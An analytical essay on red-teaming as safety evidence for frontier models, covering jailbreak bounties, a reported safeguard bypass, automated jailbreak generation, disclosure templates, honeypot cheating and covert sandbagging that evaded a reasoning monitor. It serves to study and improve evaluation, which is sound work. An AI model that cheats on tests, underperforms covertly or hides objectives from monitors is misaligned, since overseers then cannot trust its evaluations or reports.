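Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) used effort as a measure of safety, reporting that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. One outside partner found that the model complied with no harmful single-message cyber requests, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Anthropic said that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to detect before anyone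 could use them at scale.

The bounty hunters spent 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which by the rule of three suggests that people like them would need at least 330 hours on average to find one. The UK institute's experts could need much less time, since the announcement reported that the institute had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak in a brief period of initial testing.

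Three days after the model's public release, the US government imposed export controls on it after learning that researchers at Amazon could get past its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. According to SecurityWeek, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator had also claimed to have broken the model shortly after its release.

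Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that someone had bypassed the restriction within days. That is true of the Amazon finding, but whether it refutes Anthropic's claim depends on how much the researchers gained. Anthropic tested other models on the same vulnerabilities and found that many weaker ones could also identify them, and that every model it tried, including much smaller ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic classed the bypass as minor because it unlocked routine defensive work that the safeguards blocked only as a precaution.

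Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion because its main product was offline, but the conclusion has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and said the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic also says CAISI, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

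On the published facts, the narrow claim held: when the model returned on 1 July, Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak. But the claim covered only universal jailbreaks. A member of the public who heard that a thousand hours of attacks had failed would probably not have expected anyone to get forbidden output from the model in its first week.

*One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* reports that 11 jailbreaks from 0DIN's catalogue worked on Fable 5, compared with 130 on the earlier Claude Opus 4.7. 0DIN calls 11 a minimum because the suspension cut its testing short. The company buys jailbreaks from researchers and sells protection against them, so it gains from reports that models are vulnerable. If the two tests were similar, Fable 5 was much harder to break with existing methods, though people who had never taken part in Anthropic's bounty could still break it.

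### One success can serve thousands

In the uplift model, each attacker works alone, but real attackers can copy jailbreaks that others have posted online. The relevant measure is therefore the effort needed to obtain a jailbreak, which may be far less than the effort needed to discover one.

In the example with 50 attackers, a public jailbreak removes the extra 100 days that the stronger safeguards impose, so harm accumulates at $20 million a year instead of $1 million. To keep the annual total below $2 million, the company could leave the assistant open for no more than about 19 days a year. A safeguard that takes months to break can therefore still fail the test if the company needs three weeks to repair it.

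This calculation overstates the risk in one respect, because it assumes that harm rises as soon as the jailbreak appears. A novice still has to question the model, do the rest of the work and avoid being caught. Clymer and colleagues simulated a case in which safeguards suddenly collapse and every attacker can use the model freely. With their example figures, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable level. A developer who repaired the safeguards or restricted access within a month would be acting well before then.

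The three months depend on the figures chosen and on the assumption that publicity doesn't attract more attackers, though a jailbreak that makes the news might well attract some. The simulation also concerns a crime that takes weeks of questions. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a response time of a month would be too slow if a jailbroken model could help someone cause great harm within a few days, and they leave that problem unsolved.

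### Repair, monitoring and continuing bounties

If jailbreaks spread, a developer can't rely on a single measurement taken before release. In the plan that Clymer and colleagues describe, the red team keeps working while the model is in use. Its members look for new methods themselves and search social media and black markets, with the same budget that a novice would have. When a jailbreak becomes easy to obtain, the testers take less time and the estimated risk rises, so the developer can act before the risk reaches the limit.

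The developer can also pay people who report jailbreaks, and buy jailbreaks on black markets if the price drops to what a novice might pay. It can then retrain its classifiers every 24 hours on whatever it has found. If each repair works, an attacker who needs answers spread over several weeks would have to keep finding new jailbreaks.

Anthropic took several of these steps after the Amazon report. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also opened a new bounty with HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and set up a team to monitor the reporting channels around the clock. It had already begun storing all traffic to and from its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

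This is reasonable evidence that a company can repair a known jailbreak in about two weeks. It is weaker evidence that a company can do so while a model is in use, because Fable 5 was unavailable throughout the repair. The 99 per cent figure applies only to the technique in the report, and someone may find a variant that the new classifier misses. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, users had already complained that the model was too restrictive, and the new filter rejects harmless programming work more often. If a company made every repair by blocking more requests, its model would become safer, but eventually few people would want to use it.

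Developers also need to decide which reports are urgent. Anthropic has drafted a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak of a model's cyber safeguards on four points:

- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain it

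The total score determines a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new is level 0, whatever its other scores.

The fourth point deals with sharing. A technique that took months of specialist work scores zero for ease of access while a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, and gets full marks once it is public, even though the model and the jailbreak haven't changed. The score on the first point can fall over time. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak that gets a model to find a famous software flaw would have been serious in 2021, when nobody else could find the flaw, but is trivial now that every scanner can.

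Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has since released the first version of an industry framework for rating jailbreaks. If companies adopt it, outsiders will find it easier to tell whether a model that someone "broke within days" revealed anything important. The ratings will still involve judgement, and the company that sells the model has a reason to judge leniently.

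### Whether paid testers resemble attackers

The argument from effort works only if the red team is at least as good as the attackers it represents. Clymer and colleagues require the testers to be more competent on average than individual novices, with equal or better resources and a strong incentive to succeed. They warn, for example, that employees who own shares in the developer may not want to delay a release, and that contractors may get bored and stop looking for new methods.

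Their remedy is to hire people with a record of evading safeguards and pay them a wage plus a bonus for success. The developer drops contractors who do much worse than the rest and makes sure no tester profits if the model is released. To add variety, it also offers a public bounty that pays only for success. Bounty hunters have a clear motive, but they can quit after an hour if the prize doesn't seem worth the trouble, so their total hours may include many short, half-hearted attempts.

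Even with good incentives, testers differ from real attackers. They can't break the law, for example by using stolen identities to replace banned accounts. Clymer and colleagues ask experts to estimate how much difference this would make. Criminals may also care more about the result than any bonus could make a tester care. But most people with a criminal motive have never jailbroken a model, and a professional team is likely to be much faster than they are. A competent red team's time therefore probably underestimates how long the novice in the threat model would need.

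A safety case that rules out attacks by novices with $30,000 does not apply to a government or a wealthy criminal group, which could easily spend 800 hours on an attack. Anthropic broadened Fable 5's restrictions on biology partly because it was worried about well-resourced attackers, who could employ their own red team.

How quickly testers find weaknesses depends as much on their access as on their skill. When the UK institute tested OpenAI's biosecurity safeguards, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some protections removed, and internal guidance on what counts as misuse. The testers could also have individual protections switched off and read the reasoning of the programs that monitor the model. An outsider with an ordinary account would have none of this and would presumably take much longer to find the same weaknesses.

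Six hours with such help might therefore correspond to several days or several months without it. A developer could measure the difference by giving the same task to a second team with ordinary accounts, and to a third team of untrained novices who also have ordinary accounts. The ratios between the teams' times would make the institute's figures far more useful in a safety case. Until someone measures them, a quick success by experts with such help is good evidence that a weakness exists, but only rough evidence of how much effort a criminal would need to find it.

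### What AI assistance does to an hour

Testers can also do more in an hour than they used to because they can automate attacks. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times reporter describes how a model refused to give testers at the UK AI Security Institute instructions for making a lethal mixture. They then used a custom program to send it thousands of automated questions until it complied. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best defended systems. A tester who runs such a program overnight may record only half an hour of work.

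Suppose software like this makes the attackers in the example ten times faster. The 800 hours needed to evade the stronger safeguards fall to 80, and the whole attack takes 30 days instead of 120. If 30 per cent of the attackers would keep going for 30 days, the harm added each year rises from $1 million to $15 million, although nobody has changed the assistant or its safeguards. An estimate of the effort an attack takes is therefore out of date as soon as attackers get better tools than the red team had.

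Clymer and colleagues deal with this by letting testers use any resource a novice could obtain, including other AI models. This works if the developer repeats the test often enough. A measurement in hours is then incomplete without the tools, the computing costs and the date. Money may be the better unit for automated attacks, since running a program for a thousand hours takes little patience. The share of attackers who persist would then depend on what they can afford as well as how long they are willing to work.

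Automated attacks may also be easier to notice. Thousands of refused requests from one account are the kind of pattern that leads to a ban, so the attacker would have to spread them over many accounts or send them slowly. A test that switches off bans and monitoring will therefore underestimate the effort an automated attack takes, unless the developer adds the effort of avoiding detection to the estimate.

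### Harms that need no effort

The effort an attack takes is irrelevant to users who aren't attacking anything, such as someone in distress who gets dangerous advice from an assistant. A company could prove that a universal jailbreak takes 1,600 hours to find and still not know how often its assistant gives such advice.

The argument is also weak for crimes that need only one or two answers, because an attacker can then use a narrow trick instead of a universal one. It's difficult to apply where there are many ways to cause the same kind of harm, since Clymer and colleagues note that a set of test requests is unlikely to represent them all. They suggest testing the requests that should be easiest to get past the safeguards, because someone who fails at those will probably fail at the rest. The developer would need evidence that these really are the easiest. The institute's times were ten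 minutes for some subjects and five hours for others, so a poor choice of requests could make the safeguards look much stronger than they are.

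## What developers may claim, and what they do claim

The number of hours a red team worked is useful to outsiders only if the developer publishes it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a short safety summary and a long system card. In the summary, *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI cites "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing" as part of its evidence that the model is harder to jailbreak. Readers can't tell from that sentence how many people did the testing, how long they worked or what they left out. The system card contains much more detail, but most of its figures are for automated attacks.

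### Four outside firms and no qualifying jailbreak

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), four private red-teaming firms tried to jailbreak the model, using both human experts and automated tools. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies prohibit and leave the model able to do the prohibited task well.

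This is an effort claim, but OpenAI does not give the number of testers, hours or attempts, or identify any areas that the firms did not test. It does describe the firms' access in useful detail. They attacked through a testing API that showed them which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. OpenAI also says that the firms had worked on several earlier launches and knew OpenAI's policies.

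Suppose each firm's work counts as one trial and the four worked separately. With no successes in four trials, the 95 per cent upper limit on a similar firm's chance of success is 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53 per cent. The published result is therefore compatible with a fifth firm having an even chance of finding a qualifying jailbreak. The true chance may be far lower, but OpenAI would have to publish more about the firms' work to show this. For example, it could publish how often they succeed against a model with a known weakness.

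The criteria also narrow the result, since they would probably exclude a trick that works on only one question, or one that gets past the safeguards but degrades the model's output too much to produce a working attack. Excluding these is reasonable if the company is mainly worried about sustained attacks, but someone who remembers only that four firms found no jailbreaks will think the result was broader than it was.

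OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits, and the company added defences against them. It is unclear from the card whether the outside firms tested the model before or after OpenAI added these defences. OpenAI could have used one of the jailbreaks as a positive control, by leaving it unblocked in a test copy of the model and counting how many firms found it.

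The company did publish a measure of effort for the automated searches. One part of the searches used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing time on a standard type of AI chip, or about 23 years on a single chip. This figure is an underestimate because it covers only the model under attack, not the models attacking it.

OpenAI comes closest to a listed-coverage claim when it names the catastrophic cyberattacks it is most worried about:

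- an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system
- disruption of critical infrastructure, such as industrial control systems
- a major intrusion into the international financial system

However, its account of the red-teaming does not give a separate result for each of them, so readers can see what OpenAI was worried about but not how thoroughly anyone tested each concern.

### Where the percentages come from

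Most of the rates the card reports come from automated attacks. In one test, AI attackers wrote a fixed set of prompts, and OpenAI measured how often each model refused them without its other safeguards. Astra refused 97.3 per cent of the prompts in the high-risk biology category, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 5.8 per cent.

OpenAI acknowledges that the comparison favours the newer model because the attackers had designed the prompts to jailbreak earlier ones. Astra clearly resists attacks that defeated its predecessors, but the test does not show how well it would resist attacks designed for it. OpenAI reduced this problem somewhat by taking half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training the model.

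SecureBio, a biological-risk non-profit, got a lower figure with its own requests. Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra answered only 95.3 per cent of the harmless requests, down from 99 per cent. The tests used different requests and different versions of the safeguards, so both results can be right. A company that published only "97.3 per cent of dangerous biology requests refused" would leave out the information needed to interpret the number.

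Some rate claims are based on attacks by people. Gray Swan, a company that develops red-teaming tools and tests, runs public contests and reuses the attacks from them. It tested Astra on 1,810 of these attacks, all prompt injections meant to make the model do things like steal data or make unauthorised payments. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed averaged 8.5 per cent for Astra and 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

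This is one of the better-specified claims in the card, because OpenAI gives the source of the attacks, the number of attempts and the version of the model. It still applies only to a fixed collection of attacks, and a contestant who could read Astra's replies and adapt might do better.

Gray Swan has run its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* benchmark on 54 models from several companies, so readers can compare the results more fairly than figures that each company produces in its own way. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4 per cent chance of breaking the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7 per cent chance of breaking those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

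VentureBeat's comparison of older models included figures that don't establish which company's model was safer, because the testers used different attacks and measures. Anthropic reported that its defences stopped 96 per cent of prompt injections when a model was using tools, while Fujitsu found GPT-5 vulnerable to about 20 per cent of the injections it tried. The length of a system card is no better a guide, because extra pages can contain extra tests or just longer explanations. VentureBeat counted 153 pages for Claude Opus 4.5 and 55 for GPT-5.

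Developers need especially large tests to support a claim that a new model is slightly safer than the last one. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, they would detect it only about 23 per cent of the time. Astra's gains were so large that the choice of prompts was a bigger problem than the sample size.

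### Who claims that testing was comprehensive

In these documents, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims that its red-teamers examined all the ways a model could cause serious harm. OpenAI writes that universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and that it tries to make them slow and expensive to find. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests, which check whether the model respects restrictions and deals honestly with users. In the revised text, it warns that a model that passes every test may still be unreliable in other settings.

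Anthropic's wording is also narrow. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes its contents as "a set of pre-deployment evaluations". The card for Claude Fable 5 reports "internal and external red-teaming of the model's cyber safeguards", which limits the claim to one subject. The card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes external red-teaming and a live bug bounty in its discussion of prompt injection. None of these statements is evidence about how the models handle, say, medical advice.

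In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the word "comprehensive" to describe an assessment of the model's alignment rather than red-teaming. Even there, readers can tell what the assessment covered only from the list of tests that comes with it.

"Coverage" is easier to misread. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote that it had improved its safeguards' "coverage over universal jailbreaks" found by automated red-teaming. This is a kind of listed-coverage claim, because it refers to a list of jailbreaks that OpenAI already knew about, but a hurried reader could take it to mean a share of all possible jailbreaks. The Astra system card uses "coverage gain" to mean the amount of prohibited behaviour that a jailbreak unlocks, so a higher value is worse.

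The most explicit claim of comprehensive coverage is the phrase "comprehensive assessments" in the official US catalogue of security controls. Readers often assume such coverage even when no one claims it. CSET (2025), drawing on a workshop with people from universities, government and industry, observes that red-teaming indicates how a model might fail but that people often treat the result as a guarantee. Someone who hears "we will red-team this AI model for safety" may expect the model to be safe after testing. CSET recommends treating the results as "a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions".

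Developers are partly responsible for this misunderstanding. OpenAI's summary describes the testing as "rigorous", but the caveats are in the system card, which far fewer people will read. OpenAI could have included the number of testers and hours in one more sentence.

### What the rules ask for

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce those risks. The article sets no minimum number of testers or hours, and a developer can conduct and document tests without claiming to have found every flaw.

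*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) compares what developers are expected to establish under such rules with what outsiders can check. For each of 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, it estimates how much access to a model an independent evaluator would need to check the developer's claims, and how much evaluators usually get.

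They judge that outsiders could check some of the claims made under Article 55, but only if developers gave them more access than usual. California's SB-53, a 2025 law on transparency in advanced AI, does worse because it assumes access that no independent evaluator routinely has. An earlier Californian bill, SB-1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required a third party to determine whether a model was safe. SB-53 relies on disclosure and incident reports instead. Singapore's AI Verify, which turns broad principles into specific tests and questionnaires, matches claims to evidence best.

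The ratings depend partly on the researchers' judgement of what an evaluator should be able to see. They checked only four of the 21 documents against the original text, though these included Article 55 and SB-53. Their comparison is reasonable evidence that rules can require more assurance than outside testers can give, but it does not measure how often this happens.

### What testers cannot learn from behaviour

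Seth and Sankarapu mainly argue that behavioural tests, including red-teaming, cannot verify some properties that regulators care about, such as the absence of hidden objectives. Suppose one model has no hidden objective, while another has one but behaves perfectly whenever someone tests it. Both will produce the same test results, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and a clean result does not help an observer tell which model the company has built, however skilled the testers are.

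They call a safety claim "fragile" if outsiders can't reproduce the check or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true.

For example, in one test of Astra, OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted easier targets, known as honeypots, in the software that ran the test. Attacking a honeypot was cheating. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the honeypots 55.4 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. This difference is large and useful, but OpenAI describes the result as limited evidence about other tasks. It is even weaker evidence that Astra would not cheat if it could tell that nobody was watching.

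OpenAI also told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of its deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly 100 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. But Astra was following instructions, so the result shows that it can hide some behaviour, not that it tends to.

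Many safety claims are only about behaviour. A bank that wants to know whether a chat assistant will help with fraud cares about its answers, not what caused them. Seth and Sankarapu largely agree. They think behavioural tests can establish that a model has a particular ability, or set bounds on its bias and its vulnerability to attack, but they object to claims that something hidden and dangerous is absent.

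Most human red-teaming can be judged from the model's output. A person looking for jailbreaks wants to know whether a user can get harmful output, and getting such output shows that a user can. Companies can therefore report which jailbreaks they found and how much effort they spent looking without knowing anything about the model's objectives.

The reply is weaker for claims about the future. "The assistant rarely helps with fraud" is mostly about behaviour that has not happened yet, and it relies on the assumption that the assistant will act in use as it did in the tests. A hidden objective could make that assumption false. The risk may be small enough to ignore for a chatbot that recommends recipes, but it is more serious for an agent that controls a company's servers.

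The argument also holds strictly only for a model that hides its objective perfectly. If a model revealed its objective in one test out of 20, and the tests were independent, 100 tests would expose it 99.4 per cent of the time. In practice, the tests might all look alike to the model, and it would recognise either all of them or none. Behavioural tests can therefore provide good evidence against clumsy deception, especially if testers vary them, but little evidence against skilled deception.

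Seth and Sankarapu want developers to add evidence from inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple statistical test for a pattern in the model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the others. In another, teams with tools for examining a model's internals did better at finding its hidden objective than a team denied access to the data.

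One proposal is a voluntary trial in which an outside evaluator would repeat tests for hidden objectives in a secure computing environment. An independent party would set minimum standards before the trial, and the evaluator would publish the result even if the tests failed. The proposal acknowledges a strong objection: a probe can give the same reading every time without measuring the property that matters. The trial would therefore require three kinds of internal evidence to agree, though all three could still be misleading. For now, a developer can honestly report that its tests found no sign of a hidden objective and describe what they would have detected, but it can't claim that there is none.

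### What to put in the report

CSET recommends starting with what the exercise is supposed to measure. If the company wants to know how well its safeguards work, the testers should also attack a version without them, which provides an easy positive control.

CSET also suggests comparing the prompts that defeat different versions of a model by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one piece of text into another. This would be easy to calculate, but it is a doubtful measure of security. An attacker might need a month to think of a three-word change but could copy a long role-play from a website.

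CSET also suggests that companies red-team whole systems as well as models, and repeat the exercise when the model, the safeguards or the team changes. It says they could first release a model to a small group of users and tell the red team how those people use it. CSET wants companies to disclose enough for outsiders to judge an exercise, and it wants NIST to collect and publish good practice.

Kaur's template is more exact, with 22 fields that a developer would fill in for each type of harm before citing a clean result as evidence of safety. Some are as basic as the number of trials and failures, but companies often leave even these out. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found only one result with exact numbers for both failures and trials. None of the nine disclosures included the information needed to judge how closely the outcomes were related.

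The table gives invented entries for the fields that matter most for human red-teaming. In the example, three separate teams tried to get instructions for a particular weapon from the chat assistant, and all failed.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Harm and threat model | Working instructions for one named weapon, requested through an ordinary account |
| Procedure | People who adapt their attacks to the assistant's replies |
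| What counts as one trial | Five people working 100 hours each, with no contact with other teams |
| Trials and successes | 3 trials, 0 successes |
| Upper limit on a team's chance of success | 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence |
| Result against a copy with a planted flaw | 8 of 10 teams succeeded |
| Result against a model known to be acceptable | 0 of 5 teams succeeded, so the chance of success is at most 45 per cent |
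| Likelihood ratio of the clean result | (0.20 / 0.55)³, or about 0.05 |

An observer who initially thought the flaw 50 per cent likely should now think it about 5 per cent likely. But with only ten control teams, the true chance of finding the planted flaw could be as low as 44 per cent. If it were, and the chance of success against an acceptable model were 45 per cent, the three clean results would be no evidence of safety. A company that published only the 5 per cent figure would be hiding most of the uncertainty.

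Kaur presents the template as mostly reporting figures that laboratories already have. They do have the numbers of trials and failures, but the controls for a human campaign would be expensive. In this example, the three teams worked 1,500 hours in total and the 15 control teams worked 7,500. Few companies would pay for such controls for every type of harm. They could run them only for the most dangerous types and reuse them until the testers, their tools or the model changed substantially.

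The template also has a field where developers say that a harm may be too rare for any affordable test to rule out, and name the other evidence they rely on.

Kaur recommends that before companies decide whether to release a model, they publish the harms they will test, the failure rates they expect to detect and the rules they will use to decide. Otherwise, a company that planned to test 12 areas and had bad results in four could report only the other eight. Publishing the plan would also let an independent reviewer check whether the design was good enough to support the claim, which is a different job from attacking the model.

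### Rewriting a boast

Suppose the company with the chat assistant drafts this sentence for its system card: "We extensively red-teamed the assistant across all major risks." A reader cannot check any part of it. The company could replace it with four claims that draw on the first campaign, with its 50 testers and 12 failures, and on some further details invented for this example.

1. **Finding:** "Testers found 12 conversations in which the assistant gave help it should have refused. After our repairs, ten of the 12 attacks no longer work."
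2. **Effort:** "Fifty people worked 20 hours each, in typed English, through ordinary accounts. Ten of them had broken AI safeguards professionally. Nine of the 50 found all the failures."
3. **Rate:** "We read one randomly chosen conversation from each of 4,750 trial users in May and found one failure. At 95 per cent confidence, fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations in that trial contained one."
4. **Listed coverage:** "We spent five hours testing each of the 200 harms on our published list. Testers obtained prohibited help with seven of them."

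To support its claim about what it found, the company needs its logs and judging criteria, and it has to retry each attack many times after the repair. Reporting the two attacks that still work is uncomfortable, but if the company left them out, readers would assume it had fixed everything.

The claim about effort depends on accurate records of the testers' time and experience, including the hours of the 41 who found nothing. The company should also describe the testers' instructions and name any AI tools they used.

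The rate claim depends on the random sample and on the judges. The company should check the judges by mixing in conversations that contain known failures and counting how many they miss. If they miss half, the true rate could be twice as high as it appears. The claim covers users in the May trial, so the company would need another sample if it opened the assistant to children or added a web browser.

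The listed-coverage claim requires a record for each item on a list the company fixed before testing. The claim must also include the five hours, which define what the company counts as a test.

Feffer and colleagues ask developers to name the important areas they knowingly left untested. A developer could do this by adding one sentence, such as "We did not test uploaded files, voice, other languages or conversations of more than 50 messages." The GPT-6 Astra card includes a statement of this kind from the UK AI Security Institute, which tested how well people could monitor the model's reasoning. OpenAI reports that the institute had limited time and could not complete its tests of the model working as an agent. The institute's other results are easier to trust because readers know what its testing did not cover.

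The new version leaves out "all major risks" because the company has no evidence for that claim. It replaces "extensively" with "1,000 hours", so readers can decide whether that is extensive.

### What attackers could learn

A more detailed report may also help attackers. OpenAI describes the safeguards chapter of the Astra card as a public summary of an internal report, and says it left out details that attackers might find useful. CSET accepts this reason for secrecy and adds that companies have proprietary information to protect.

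Publishing working jailbreaks or lists of untested areas carries the most risk, while publishing the number of testers, their hours and their experience reveals very little to attackers. A figure such as "six hours to a universal jailbreak" might encourage some attackers, but customers would also learn from it how much protection they have.

Companies already publish some figures of this kind. OpenAI disclosed 200,000 hours of computing time for its automated attacks, so a general fear of helping attackers does not explain why it did not report the hours worked by the four outside firms. There may be another reason, such as confidentiality terms in their contracts. Gray Swan keeps its test prompts private, which also stops developers from training models on them, but it publishes the success rates and how it measures them.

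For more sensitive material, a company can give a fuller version to a smaller audience. OpenAI tests its safeguards against biological weapons with three detailed scenarios, which it does not publish but has shown to selected outside experts. A developer could likewise show its full list of untested areas to an outside organisation, and publish a general description of the list and the organisation's name. The public would have to trust that organisation, but this is better than trusting the developer alone. Some details also become safe to publish once the company has fixed a flaw and tested the fix.

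Embarrassment may be a greater obstacle to disclosure than security. A company that reports 12 failures and four untested areas looks worse than a competitor that writes "extensively red-teamed", even if the first company tested far more carefully. CSET suggests that making developers liable for harm would give them a reason to test better, but doubts that liability alone would make them more open. The harm from an AI system's output is also hard to quantify. Requiring every developer to publish the same few figures would address the problem more directly, since no company would look worse merely for being the only one to publish them.
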